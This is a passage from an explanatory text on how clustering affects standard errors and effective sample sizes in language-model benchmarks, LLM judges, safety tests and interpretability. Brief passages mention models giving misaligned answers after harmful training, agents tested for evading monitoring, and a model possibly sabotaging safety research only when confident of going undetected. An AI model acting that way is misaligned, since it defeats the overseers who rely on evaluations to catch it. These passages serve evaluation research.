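The design effect of a comparison depends on the ρ of the paired differences, which can differ greatly from the ρ of the scores. In the reading test, each model's scores have a ρ of roughly 0.3. The differences between A and B have a ρ of about zero. The differences between A and C have a ρ of 1, because all four differences within each passage are the same.

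A passage that is hard for both models lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels in the difference between them. The remaining variation is in one model's lead over the other, which changes little from passage to passage if the same passages are hard for both models, and a lot if the lead comes from a few passages.

Suppose two models each have 70% accuracy on the arithmetic benchmark, which has 100 templates with ten problems each and ρ = 0.3. If the models' accuracies on the templates have a correlation of 0.95 and the remaining variation is independent between models, the ρ of the differences is 0.02 and the design effect is 1.2 instead of 3.7. If the correlation is only 0.5, the ρ of the differences is 0.18 and the design effect is 2.6. The correct standard error of the gap is 1.9 percentage points in the first case and 3.0 in the second, while the unpaired naive formula gives 2.05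 in both.

More generally, for two models with equal score variances, the correct variance is (1 − r)D times the unpaired naive variance, where D is the design effect of the differences. The two omissions cancel only when D equals 1/(1 − r).

An analyst therefore can't apply a design effect measured on scores to a comparison. On DiagnosticIQ, for example, the p-values of 0.15 and 0.51 for the top two models suggest a design effect of about 5 for the differences, which is roughly half the design effect for the scores.

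### Ten models on MMLU-Pro

Kotawala measured the ρ of the differences for the nine pairs of adjacent models in a top-ten ranking on MMLU-Pro, using its 14 subjects as clusters. The median ρ was only 0.001, but the average subject has about 859 questions, so even that gives a design effect of 1.9. A few pairs had much larger design effects. The last two columns below are calculated from Kotawala's counts of the questions that only one model in each pair got right.

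| Ranks | Gap, in points | Correlation of scores | ρ of differences | Design effect | Gap ÷ naive paired SE | Gap ÷ clustered paired SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | about 0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 0.007 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.001 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

On this leaderboard, the unpaired naive standard error is 3.7 times too large for comparing the models ranked 2 and 3. For the models ranked 4 and 5, it is 4.1 times too small if subjects are clusters.

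The models at ranks 2 and 3, calme-3.1-78b and CalmeRys-78B-Orpo, are close relatives, judging by their names, and they were both right or both wrong on 97% of the questions. The large design effects occurred in pairs from different families. Clustering probably matters less when a developer compares two versions of one model than when a buyer compares two companies' models.

Because of these design effects, clustering increases the number of pairs that MMLU-Pro is too small to resolve from four to six of nine. Kotawala calls a pair unresolved if the gap is less than 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for significance at the 5% level plus 0.84 for 80% power), so a gap can be significant but unresolved. Of the two pairs that clustering adds, the gap between ranks 4 and 5 is still significant, at 2.6 standard errors, but the gap between ranks 5 and 6 is not.

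Because fourteen clusters are few, Kotawala checked whether the count of six depends on the particular subjects. Resampling the subjects 1,000 times gave six unresolved pairs in 55% of cases, five in 45%, and four only once. Leaving out one subject at a time gave five when the omitted subject was health, law or psychology, and six for the other 11. The shift away from four therefore seems reliable, but five and six are almost equally plausible. Which of the two results depends mostly on ranks 4 and 5, which were unresolved in 55% of the resamples.

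Kotawala also tried other clusters, with less informative results. Splitting every subject in half left five pairs unresolved, but this treats the two halves as independent, which roughly halves the large design effects. Grouping questions by difficulty left all nine pairs unresolved. Kotawala measured difficulty by how many of the same ten models solved each question, so those groups come partly from the outcomes under test and are little help in identifying which questions share an origin.

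None of these checks can show whether the subjects are clusters or strata. For a claim about only these 14 subjects, the count is still four.

For ranks 4 and 5, it might be more useful to compare the models subject by subject. A ρ of 0.036 means that the gap, which averages 6.6 points, has a standard deviation of about 9 points across subjects. If the variation is roughly normal, the lower-ranked model is ahead in about a quarter of subjects. Someone choosing a model for legal work would want to know whether law is one of them.

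### GSM-Symbolic and the claim about reasoning

Researchers can also compare one model's scores on two related sets of items. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 100 original GSM8K questions and on 50 sets of rewritten versions with new names and numbers. They reported that models' scores on the originals were often more than one standard deviation from the centre of their scores on the rewritten sets, usually above it, and said this held for 21 of the 25 models. They suggested that the originals might have been in the models' training data. They also noted that scores varied between rewritten sets, and hypothesized that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

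The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalyzed the published summary scores using Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the rewritten questions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference.

The spread between sets was also no larger than chance would produce. Gemma2-9b-it had 79% accuracy, which should give a standard deviation of about 4.1 points between independent sets of 100 questions. The observed standard deviation was only 3.0 points. Every set used the same 100 templates, so differences in difficulty between templates could not add to the spread. The reduction from 4.1 to 3.0 implies a ρ of about 0.46 between questions from the same template.

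The same fact weakens the reanalysis, because Fisher's test treats the original and rewritten questions as independent samples. They share templates, so the test ignores both pairing and clustering. Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. That drop is about 1.9 standard errors in an unpaired test, but 2.6 if the standard error is taken to be the 3.0-point spread between sets built from the same templates. The smaller standard error is appropriate for a claim about these 100 templates, or for any claim if rewriting has the same effect on every template. The unpaired test has probably missed some real drops.

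Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and kept the result for every question. They fitted a mixed model with a separate baseline difficulty for each template, then resampled whole templates 2,000 times to get p-values. This accounts for both pairing and clustering. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the rewritten questions. After a Holm correction, which adjusts for running 20 tests, only phi-2's drop from 60.0% to 39.7% remained significant.

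The new runs also cast doubt on two of the four significant differences in the earlier reanalysis. Gemma-7b had apparently fallen from 50% to 25.6%, but in the new run it fell only from 48.0% to 47.7%. Llama3-8b had apparently improved from 61% to 74.6%, but this time it fell from 55.0% to 47.4%. In Długosz and colleagues' transcription of the original results, each of these models has exactly the same average and standard deviation on the rewritten questions as its instruction-tuned version. This looks like a copying error in the original table, which calculating the standard error differently would not have fixed.

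The evidence for a small general decline is stronger than the evidence for a decline in any particular model. In the new runs, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the rewritten questions. ICLR Blogposts also compared seven models, one from each family, and got a p-value of 0.047 with the largest models and 0.078 with the smallest. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be easier than a typical rewrite, every model would appear to decline, so the 19 declines are much weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be.

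The original questions do seem to be easier. Długosz and colleagues found that the rewritten ones contain systematically larger numbers. When they allowed for this, the decline was no longer significant for four of the eight models. A model that reasons correctly but sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes would also do worse on larger numbers.

One of the original findings clearly held up. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to each question, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, accuracy fell by 17.5 to 65.7 points. ICLR Blogposts found the drop significant for every model. The drops are so large that their significance doesn't depend on the finer details of how standard errors are calculated. Their significance doesn't settle what they show about reasoning, however, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

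### A comparison where clustering changed nothing

In Chatbot Arena, a person types a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. Each vote is a paired comparison, because both models answered the same prompt. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) compared naive standard errors with ones clustered by prompt for 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 non-tied votes. The median ratio between the two was 1.000, and even the 99th percentile was below 1.001.

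Over 99.9% of the clusters, each made up of the votes on one prompt for one pair of models, contained a single vote, and the largest contained two. When a cluster has one vote (m = 1), the design effect is 1 whatever the value of ρ, so the result doesn't show that votes on the same prompt are uncorrelated. It can't be applied to MT-Bench, where several people judge the answers to each question.

Lee identified prompts by Arena's question ID and did not test clustering by voter. A person who casts many votes may consistently prefer longer answers, for example, which would make their votes correlated even if every prompt is different. Even a small correlation could matter if the clusters were large. By Lee's calculations, a test with 90% power to detect a 55% to 45% preference needs 1,051 independent votes. If all the votes formed one cluster with a ρ of 0.001, the effective sample size could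 never exceed 1,000, so no number of votes would be enough. This is a worst case, since real votes come from many voters who each form a separate cluster, but it would be worth checking how many votes the most active voters cast.

### Testing many pairs

A leaderboard of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten models were equally good, applying a valid 5% test to every pair would still produce about two significant differences on average. The usual remedy is a stricter cutoff. For 40 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction divides 5% by 40, which raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors. Kotawala calculates that this multiplies the required number of items by 2.11.

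Such corrections assume that each p-value is correct, and a naive standard error inflates the false-positive rate by a much larger factor at strict cutoffs. If the design effect of the differences is 4, a cutoff of 3.23 naive standard errors is only 1.61 true standard errors. Each test then has a false-positive rate of about 11% instead of 0.125%, and 40 comparisons between equally good models would produce about four false positives on average, despite the correction. An analyst should therefore use clustered standard errors for the differences before correcting for the number of comparisons.

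## Repeated answers, repeated judgments and tests that find no failures

Evaluators often run the same prompt many times to average out the randomness in a model's answers. The answers to each prompt form a cluster, so an evaluation with 50 answers to each of 100 prompts has 5,000 rows of data but only 100 clusters.

### What repeated answers can remove

Miller splits a score into the model's average on a prompt, x, and the luck of one run, ε. Averaging K answers to each of n prompts divides the variance of the luck by K and leaves the variance of x alone:

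variance of the mean = [Var(x) + average Var(ε)/K] / n

Miller works through a case in which x, the model's chance of success on a prompt, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12. A right-or-wrong answer has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 over the prompts. Luck in the answers therefore makes up two thirds of the total variance of 1/4, and that is the most that repeats can remove. Averaging two answers per prompt removes a third of the total variance, averaging four removes half, and averaging six removes five ninths.

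The same limit follows from the ceiling on effective sample size. The correlation ρ between two answers to one prompt is (1/12)/(1/4), or 1/3, so a prompt can never be worth more than 1/ρ = 3 independent observations. For 100 such prompts, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Answers per prompt | For a claim about new prompts | For a claim about these 100 prompts | If all answers were independent |
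|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With 10,000 answers, the naive standard error is almost six times too small for a claim about new prompts.

With real models, there may be less random variation between runs to average away. In the study of 99 coding problems described earlier, about 80% of problems had the same result on all five runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* calculates that unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval for new problems by 14% for the median system and by 23% for the most variable one. These figures apply to a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so at higher temperatures there would probably be more variation to average away.

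Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the luck. Suppose the prompts in the example are true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token. At temperature zero, every chance of success above 1/2 becomes 1 and every chance below 1/2 becomes 0. This removes the luck but triples Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4, so one answer per prompt is as noisy as before, and repeats no longer reduce the noise. The average score can also change. If the chances of success are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, it rises from 67% to 75%. For questions that need no written reasoning, Miller recommends scoring the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which removes the luck without any repeats.

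### When repeats are worth their cost

If new prompts are freely available, an evaluator should take one answer from each. For a fixed total of T answers, with K answers per prompt, the variance is [K × Var(x) + average Var(ε)]/T, which is smallest at K = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a method that compares models by the probabilities they give to text.

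New prompts usually cost something, and the earlier formula for the best number of items per source then applies, with prompts as the sources and answers as the items. On the coding problems, repeated answers become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer. Five answers per problem is the best number when a problem costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much as an answer, but a somewhat wrong choice does little harm. If a problem costs only 7 to 9 times as much, taking five answers makes the interval 9% wider than the best number would.

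An evaluator can also run out of questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to use a fixed budget on 200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to use new questions first and, once those ran out, new wordings of the prompt.

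Repeats are most valuable when the claim concerns only the prompts tested, as when a company wants to know how reliably a model handles its own 200 standard tasks. Var(x) then no longer adds to the uncertainty, and every extra answer reduces the variance that remains. Repeats also show how large that variance is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between covering more tasks on a list and repeating some of them. If repeated runs of a task agree, chance must have little effect on the result, so the interval can be narrower. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 answers per model, this method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. Miller's ceiling applies to claims about tasks outside the list, so it doesn't conflict with this result.

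Even for claims about new prompts, a pilot can reasonably include two or three runs of each prompt. With only one run per prompt, the analyst can't separate luck from difficulty, and so can't tell whether more repeats would help.

### Thousands of answers from a few prompts

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty language models 225 vignettes about cultural values. Each vignette ends with a choice between two defensible actions, such as a more traditional and a more secular one. Most models answered every vignette 30 times, or 6,750 answers each.

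Didenko and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so the 30 answers to each vignette were almost always the same. The median ρ was 0.985, and the effective sample size was between 214 and 296 for every model. Counting each answer as a separate observation would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. The researchers avoided this by averaging the answers to each vignette and counting each vignette as one observation.

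Their main run still used 148,500 answers, when 4,500 would have given nearly the same precision. The extra answers show how consistent the models are, but they can't reveal a bias that affects every repeat. The two options always appeared in the same order, and the option that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 vignettes where an automatic check could identify it. A model that favours the second option would do so in all 30 repeats. An early pilot found no substantial order effect, but its sample size and effect sizes are missing from the records. The researchers acknowledge that swapping the order is a better use of a fixed budget than repetition, and they plan to swap it for some of the models.

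In tests of a model's behaviour, paraphrases can add a further layer of repetition. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studies a model that gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. Nadaf treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. This reduces the counts a great deal:

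| Set of tests | Judged answers | Independent units |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers from models early in training | 5,200 | 8 |
| Attempts to prevent or induce misalignment | 2,100 | 83 |
| Training on different numbers of subjects | 670 per training run | 52 |

In the second set, the harmfully trained model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the 2,100 answers had been independent, the interval would have been 3.5 times narrower, extending about 1.9 points either side of the estimate.

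Nadaf then removed certain directions from the model's activations throughout training, and the misaligned answers disappeared on all 83 prompts. This effect is so large that the choice of unit doesn't change the conclusion. The choice matters more for a weaker intervention, which restricted how training could change the model's weights. Its p-value was 0.033 with the 195 prompt variants as units and 0.052 with the 75 underlying prompts.

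Nadaf had saved only the overall rates for the 670 answers, so could not calculate a clustered standard error. Nadaf instead computed the interval as if there had been only 52 answers. For one rate of 26.9%, this gave an interval from 16.7% to 40.2%. The method is a sensible fallback when a researcher has only a total, because it amounts to assuming ρ = 1.

The choice of prompts can matter more than any of this. Nadaf recounts that the researchers who discovered this kind of misalignment found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions they had registered in advance. Sampling more answers to the eight questions would not have revealed this difference.

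### Ten votes from one judge

Many evaluations use a language model as a judge to grade another model's answers. The judge's verdicts are partly random too, so some evaluators run it several times on each answer and take the majority verdict.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much this adds. They had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference, and collected ten ratings of each answer at a temperature of 0.7. The answers came from VerifyBench, which has human labels. To avoid counting agreement about the truth as correlation, they measured ρ separately among correct and incorrect answers.

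On the main part of the benchmark, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Across all settings, including a harder set of answers, treating the ten ratings as independent typically made the standard error about 2.7 times too small. More ratings would hardly have helped. For example, with the benchmark's own prompt, the most consistent judge had a ρ of 0.885, so its ten ratings were equivalent to 1.12 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.13.

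Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments reduces a judge's random errors, but not the errors it makes consistently. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of grading correctly on half of the answers and a 30% chance on the other half. The majority of nine votes is right 90% of the time on the first half and 10% on the second, so the grades become more consistent but average accuracy stays at 50%. In Zhang and Martinez's simulations, ten votes raised accuracy from 86% to almost 100% when the votes were independent, but did not improve it when the votes were correlated at ρ = 0.9.

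Consistent mistakes can also distort estimates of a judge's error rates. Some methods make these estimates without human labels, from how often the judge's ratings of the same answer disagree. If they assume the ratings are independent, a judge that makes the same mistake every time looks accurate. Zhang and Martinez fitted a model with this assumption in 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the rate calculated from human labels. When the model allowed for correlation, 90% of the intervals on the main part of the benchmark contained it.

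A few human labels can help more than many extra votes. For judges that could barely tell good answers from bad, labelling 5% of the answers reduced the error in the estimated share of correct answers from 29 points to 3. This result probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the labelled answers to match the true proportions.

### Panels of different judges

Different models often make the same mistakes, though their votes should be less alike than one model's repeated votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth 2.2 independent votes. A panel of any size with that correlation would be worth at most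 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even on the 319 pairs where all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli chose many pairs on which people disagree, but Kohli found that the difficulty of such pairs explained only about 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%.

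Other panels give similar numbers:

- *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns the labelling of product data for online shops, reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family adds more than a new prompt.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a panel of ten open-weight judges at 3.5 votes.

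A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than each of its members, although Kohli's panel had no clear lead over its best member. But counting the votes as separate observations when comparing two models is a mistake. If ten judges assess 100 pairs of answers, the analyst has 100 observations, each an average of ten votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that treating the votes as 1,000 observations can change the conclusion of a test.

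### When a safety test finds no failures

A safety test that finds no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of all prompts, the chance that it passes n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, which is roughly 3/n. If a model passes all of 300 independent prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates a bound of 0.57% for the 520 harmful requests in the public benchmark AdvBench.

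Now suppose the 300 prompts come from 30 templates with ten prompts each. If ρ = 1, the evaluator has effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5%. If ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is 55, so the bound is about 5%.

Kaur cautions that this second calculation is only an approximation, because 55 is not a number of trials that anyone ran. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each template's failure rate from a beta distribution, as Bowyer and colleagues' method does for accuracy. For 30 templates of ten, the three ways of calculating the bound compare as follows:

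| ρ | Using the effective sample size | Beta-binomial model | Highest bound for any pattern of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The last two columns differ because the same ρ can describe different patterns of failure. In the least favourable pattern at ρ = 0.5, the model never fails on about 90% of templates and fails about half the time on the rest. A random set of 30 templates has a 5% chance of including none of the templates where the model fails. The beta distribution spreads the same overall failure rate over more templates, so the test is more likely to find a failure. An evaluator who doesn't know the pattern should use the last column.

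The evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures. Every score is the same, so the variance between and within templates is zero, and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. The bootstrap doesn't help either, because every resample is also free of failures. The estimate has to come from other data, such as results from an older model or a version without safeguards that sometimes fails on the same templates. But the tested model's remaining failures may cluster differently. Without a good estimate, it seems safest to assume ρ = 1 and report the bound calculated from the number of templates, which requires no other data.

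### Four hundred clean answers

The difference is largest when a test samples a few scenarios many times. Before any harmful training, Nadaf's model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. If each answer had come from an independent prompt, the 95% upper bound on the rate of misaligned answers would be 0.7%. But the test took 50 answers to each of eight questions, so if answers to the same question are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the bound is 31%. The result is good evidence about how the model answers those eight questions, but only weak evidence about questions in general.

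A larger example is *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which tests AI agents for behaviour such as evading monitoring. Its 400 cases consist of 20 scenarios, each in 20 versions that change the surface details but keep the underlying risk. If an agent behaved well in all 400, the upper bound on its failure rate would be between 0.7% and 14%, depending on how strongly the versions of a scenario are correlated. The lower figure assumes that the versions are independent, which is hard to defend because they share the structure that is supposed to cause the failure.

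Finding no failures is also weaker evidence when the tests may not include the situations in which a model would fail. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, placed three Anthropic models in simulated work at an AI laboratory and found no sabotage of safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) acknowledges that the tests covered a limited set of scenarios and that a model might commit sabotage only when it was confident of going undetected. If so, more scenarios of the same kind would tighten the upper bound on the failure rate without making sabotage any easier to find.

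Evaluators also need to count failures and trials in the same unit. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per answer, which is what matters to users.

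The unit is even larger when a human expert attacks a model and adapts each attempt to the model's last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial must start fresh, with a different expert or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

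## Counting tokens, documents and model components in interpretability

Interpretability studies can easily collect very large samples. Running a language model over 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each gives a million activations at every layer. Activations from the same document resemble each other, so treating all million as independent would make almost any standard error tiny and could understate the uncertainty.

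### Why nearby activations are alike

Activations at neighbouring positions resemble each other partly because attention brings information from earlier tokens into each position, and neighbouring positions share almost all of their earlier tokens. A document also usually keeps the same topic, language and style throughout, so the parts of the activations that represent these change slowly.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this resemblance. They subtracted the average activation at each position and rescaled the rest so that its average squared length was 1. The autocorrelation at lag τ is then the average dot product of two activations τ tokens apart:

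c(τ) = average of φ(T − τ) · φ(T)

Here φ(T) is the activation at the last token of a text. The autocorrelation is 1 at lag zero, and 0 at any lag where the two activations are unrelated.

They calculated it for every layer of five models, using 500 texts. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, tested on a large text collection, The Pile, the correlation faded within a few tokens in the earliest layers. In deeper layers, it decayed more slowly and levelled off above zero. The other four models behaved similarly, though the pattern was noisier in the smallest, Pythia-160M. Cagnetta and Acevedo present these results only as graphs and do not convert them into effective sample sizes.

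To find out what sustains the correlation, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of them active at once. They picked long stretches of text on which one feature stayed active, removed features from the activations, and measured how much the autocorrelation within those stretches changed:

| Model, on The Pile | One persistent feature removed | All active features removed | One short-lived feature removed |
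|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −3.9% | −58.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −3.2% | −53.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | −4.4% | −68.1% | −0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.8% | −65.8% | −0.2% |
| Pythia-160M | −12.2% | −43.7% | −0.7% |

One feature out of many thousands accounts for a noticeable share of the correlation, which supports the idea that persistent features sustain it. The comparison with short-lived features is a little unfair because those features were also weaker. In Gemma 2 9B, on a different set of texts, a typical short-lived feature made up 0.29% of the activation's squared length while active, compared with 1.2% for a persistent one. The middle column is less informative because removing every active feature removes most of the activation.

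### The effective number of tokens

The simplest statistic to correct is the average activation over a text. Many probes are just the difference between two such averages.

The derivation works as it did for benchmark items, by adding up variances and covariances. A text of T tokens contributes T variances. It has T − τ pairs of tokens at lag τ, and each pair counts twice because it has two orders. So:

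variance of the mean = (σ²/T) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − τ/T) c(τ)]

The sum runs over lags from 1 to T − 1, and σ² is the average squared distance of an activation from the overall mean. If the correlation fades over a distance much shorter than the text, τ/T is close to zero wherever c(τ) matters, which leaves:

effective number of tokens = T / [1 + 2 Σ c(τ)]

Suppose the correlation between two tokens is multiplied by 0.9 with each additional token of distance, so that c(τ) = 0.9^τ. The sum 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … is 9, so the design effect is 1 + 2 × 9 = 19, and 1,000 tokens count as about 53 independent ones. In general, a decay factor of r gives a design effect of (1 + r)/(1 − r). With r = 0.5, 1,000 tokens would count as about 333.

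The formula assumes that correlation depends only on the distance between two tokens, not on their position in the text. This is rarely quite true. In a small model that Cagnetta and Acevedo trained on artificial sequences, correlation dropped sharply wherever a hidden variable stopped governing the text, and paragraph breaks and changes of subject could cause similar drops in real documents. The first token fits the assumption especially badly because its activation vector can be ten to a hundred times longer than those of other tokens, so it is best to leave it out. The formula also requires c(τ) averaged over all pairs of tokens, whereas the published curves pair each token only with the last one.

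This autocorrelation applies only to the average activation vector. It is an average over all directions in activation space, weighted by how much the activations vary along each. A probe uses a single direction, and its scores might stay correlated for two tokens or for two hundred. To get the effective sample size for a probe's average score, an analyst should calculate c(τ) from that probe's scores.

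### What a whole document has in common

The short formula fails when the correlation levels off above zero, as it did in the deeper layers. Cagnetta and Acevedo showed that this flat part comes from a component shared by every token in a text. When they subtracted each text's average activation, the flat part disappeared.

Suppose the shared component accounts for a tenth of the variance and the rest fades as before, so that c(τ) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9^τ. The full formula then gives:

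| Sample | Tokens | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 documents, 1,000 tokens each | 100,000 | 860 |
| 100 documents, 2,000 tokens each | 200,000 | 920 |
| 200 documents, 1,000 tokens each | 200,000 | 1,710 |
| 100 documents, 20 tokens each, 50 apart | 2,000 | 690 |

The shared component limits each document to the equivalent of at most 1/0.1 = 10 independent tokens, however long it is. Without that component, the first sample would be equivalent to about 5,300 independent tokens. Twenty well-spaced tokens from each document give 80% of the information in all 1,000, which is useful when storing activations is expensive.

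You can easily miss the shared component if you estimate the autocorrelation from one long document, because the usual calculation subtracts that document's own average, which includes the shared component. Hurlbert's leaf bags had the same problem, since you can't measure how much spots in a lake differ using bags from only one spot.

Nobody seems to have published an effective number of tokens for activations on real text. Cagnetta and Acevedo do report how long features stay active, though, which is enough for a rough estimate of the design effect on a feature's firing rate, the share of tokens on which it is active. If a feature fires on a share f of tokens, and r is the correlation between firing at one token and firing at the next, then its average run of consecutive active tokens is about

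run length = 1 / [(1 − f)(1 − r)]

For the 1,000 most active features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average run of consecutive tokens on which a feature fired grew from 1.1 tokens at the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the network. Because these features fired on roughly 5% of tokens, an average run of 1.8 implies a correlation of r = 0.42 between adjacent tokens. If the correlation shrank by the same factor with each additional token of distance, the design effect would be only 2.4.

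But Cagnetta and Acevedo also shuffled the tokens within each text, and the average run was still between 1.1 and 1.3. After shuffling, any two tokens from a text can end up side by side, so r becomes the average correlation between all pairs of tokens in the text. This is the ρ in the ordinary design effect, with the text as the cluster. Here it is between 0.04 and 0.19. For a text of 200 tokens, about the length they used, that gives a design effect between 10 and 39, so the 200 tokens would be worth between 5 and 21 independent ones. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it treats 1,000 different features as if they were all average. Still, it suggests that correcting only for correlation between neighbouring tokens would miss most of the problem.

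*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. The researchers repeated a stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with some extra documents inserted, to test whether a document's log-probabilities reveal that the model was trained on it. One of their scores divides the average difference in log-probability between the new model and the original by a standard error based on an effective number of tokens.

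The scores of documents that neither model had seen had a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 3.2. If that standard error captured all the uncertainty, the mean would have been 0 and the standard deviation 1. A cutoff that should have flagged 1% of these documents flagged 48%. Training on the inserted documents also affected similar ones, which raised the mean. This effect varied between documents, which raised the standard deviation, because a standard error calculated within one document can't include that variation. Banaei and colleagues therefore set their thresholds using other unseen documents instead of the theoretical cutoff.

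### The document bootstrap

Resampling whole documents avoids having to model the autocorrelation at all. It is the cluster bootstrap from earlier, applied to text:

1. Label every token with its document. If several documents share a source, such as one code repository, use the source instead.
2. Draw as many documents as the dataset contains, with replacement.
3. Pool all the tokens from the drawn documents, including repeats.
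4. Recalculate the statistic from the pooled tokens, including every step that used the data, such as setting a threshold or choosing which features to report.
5. Repeat several thousand times, and take the standard error and interval from the results as before.

To compare two features, layers or models, the analyst calculates both statistics from the same resampled documents each time and records the difference. *Objective vs. Search* (Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel, 2026) used a paired document bootstrap like this to check small differences in how well language models predicted text.

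Suppose a feature fires 500 times in ten documents of 1,000 tokens each, a rate of 5%. The counts per document are 0, 0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50, 100 and 300. The naive standard error is 0.2 percentage points, but bootstrapping over documents gives 2.8, so the effective sample size is about 60 tokens, not 10,000. More than half of the firings come from the last document, and the rate without it is 2.2%. About 35% of the bootstrap samples leave that document out. With so few documents, even the bootstrap interval is unreliable, and the earlier corrections for small numbers of clusters apply.

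Storing activations for the bootstrap can take a lot of space, but the analyst needs only the token and firing counts per document to compute a firing rate. An average activation requires only one summed vector and one token count per document.

### One dataset, several effective sample sizes

Developers often use probes as alarms. A developer might run a deception probe on harmless text and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores, expecting false alarms on 5% of similar text. A different sample of harmless text would have given a slightly different threshold, and so a different false-alarm rate.

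Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, worked out how clustering affects that rate. For clusters of equal size m and a threshold that a share p of the population falls below, the variance of the share that actually falls below it is, in large samples,

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ(p)]

This is the usual design effect, except that ρ(p) is the correlation between whether one observation falls below the threshold and whether another from the same cluster does. This correlation generally changes with p, so a dataset's effective sample size depends on the threshold.

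Noonan tested this on 14,041 sentences from 946 documents, scored with a model that finds names in text. Drawing about 1,000 sentences as whole documents, 4,000 times over, gave these results:

| Threshold | ρ(p) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.135 | 217 |
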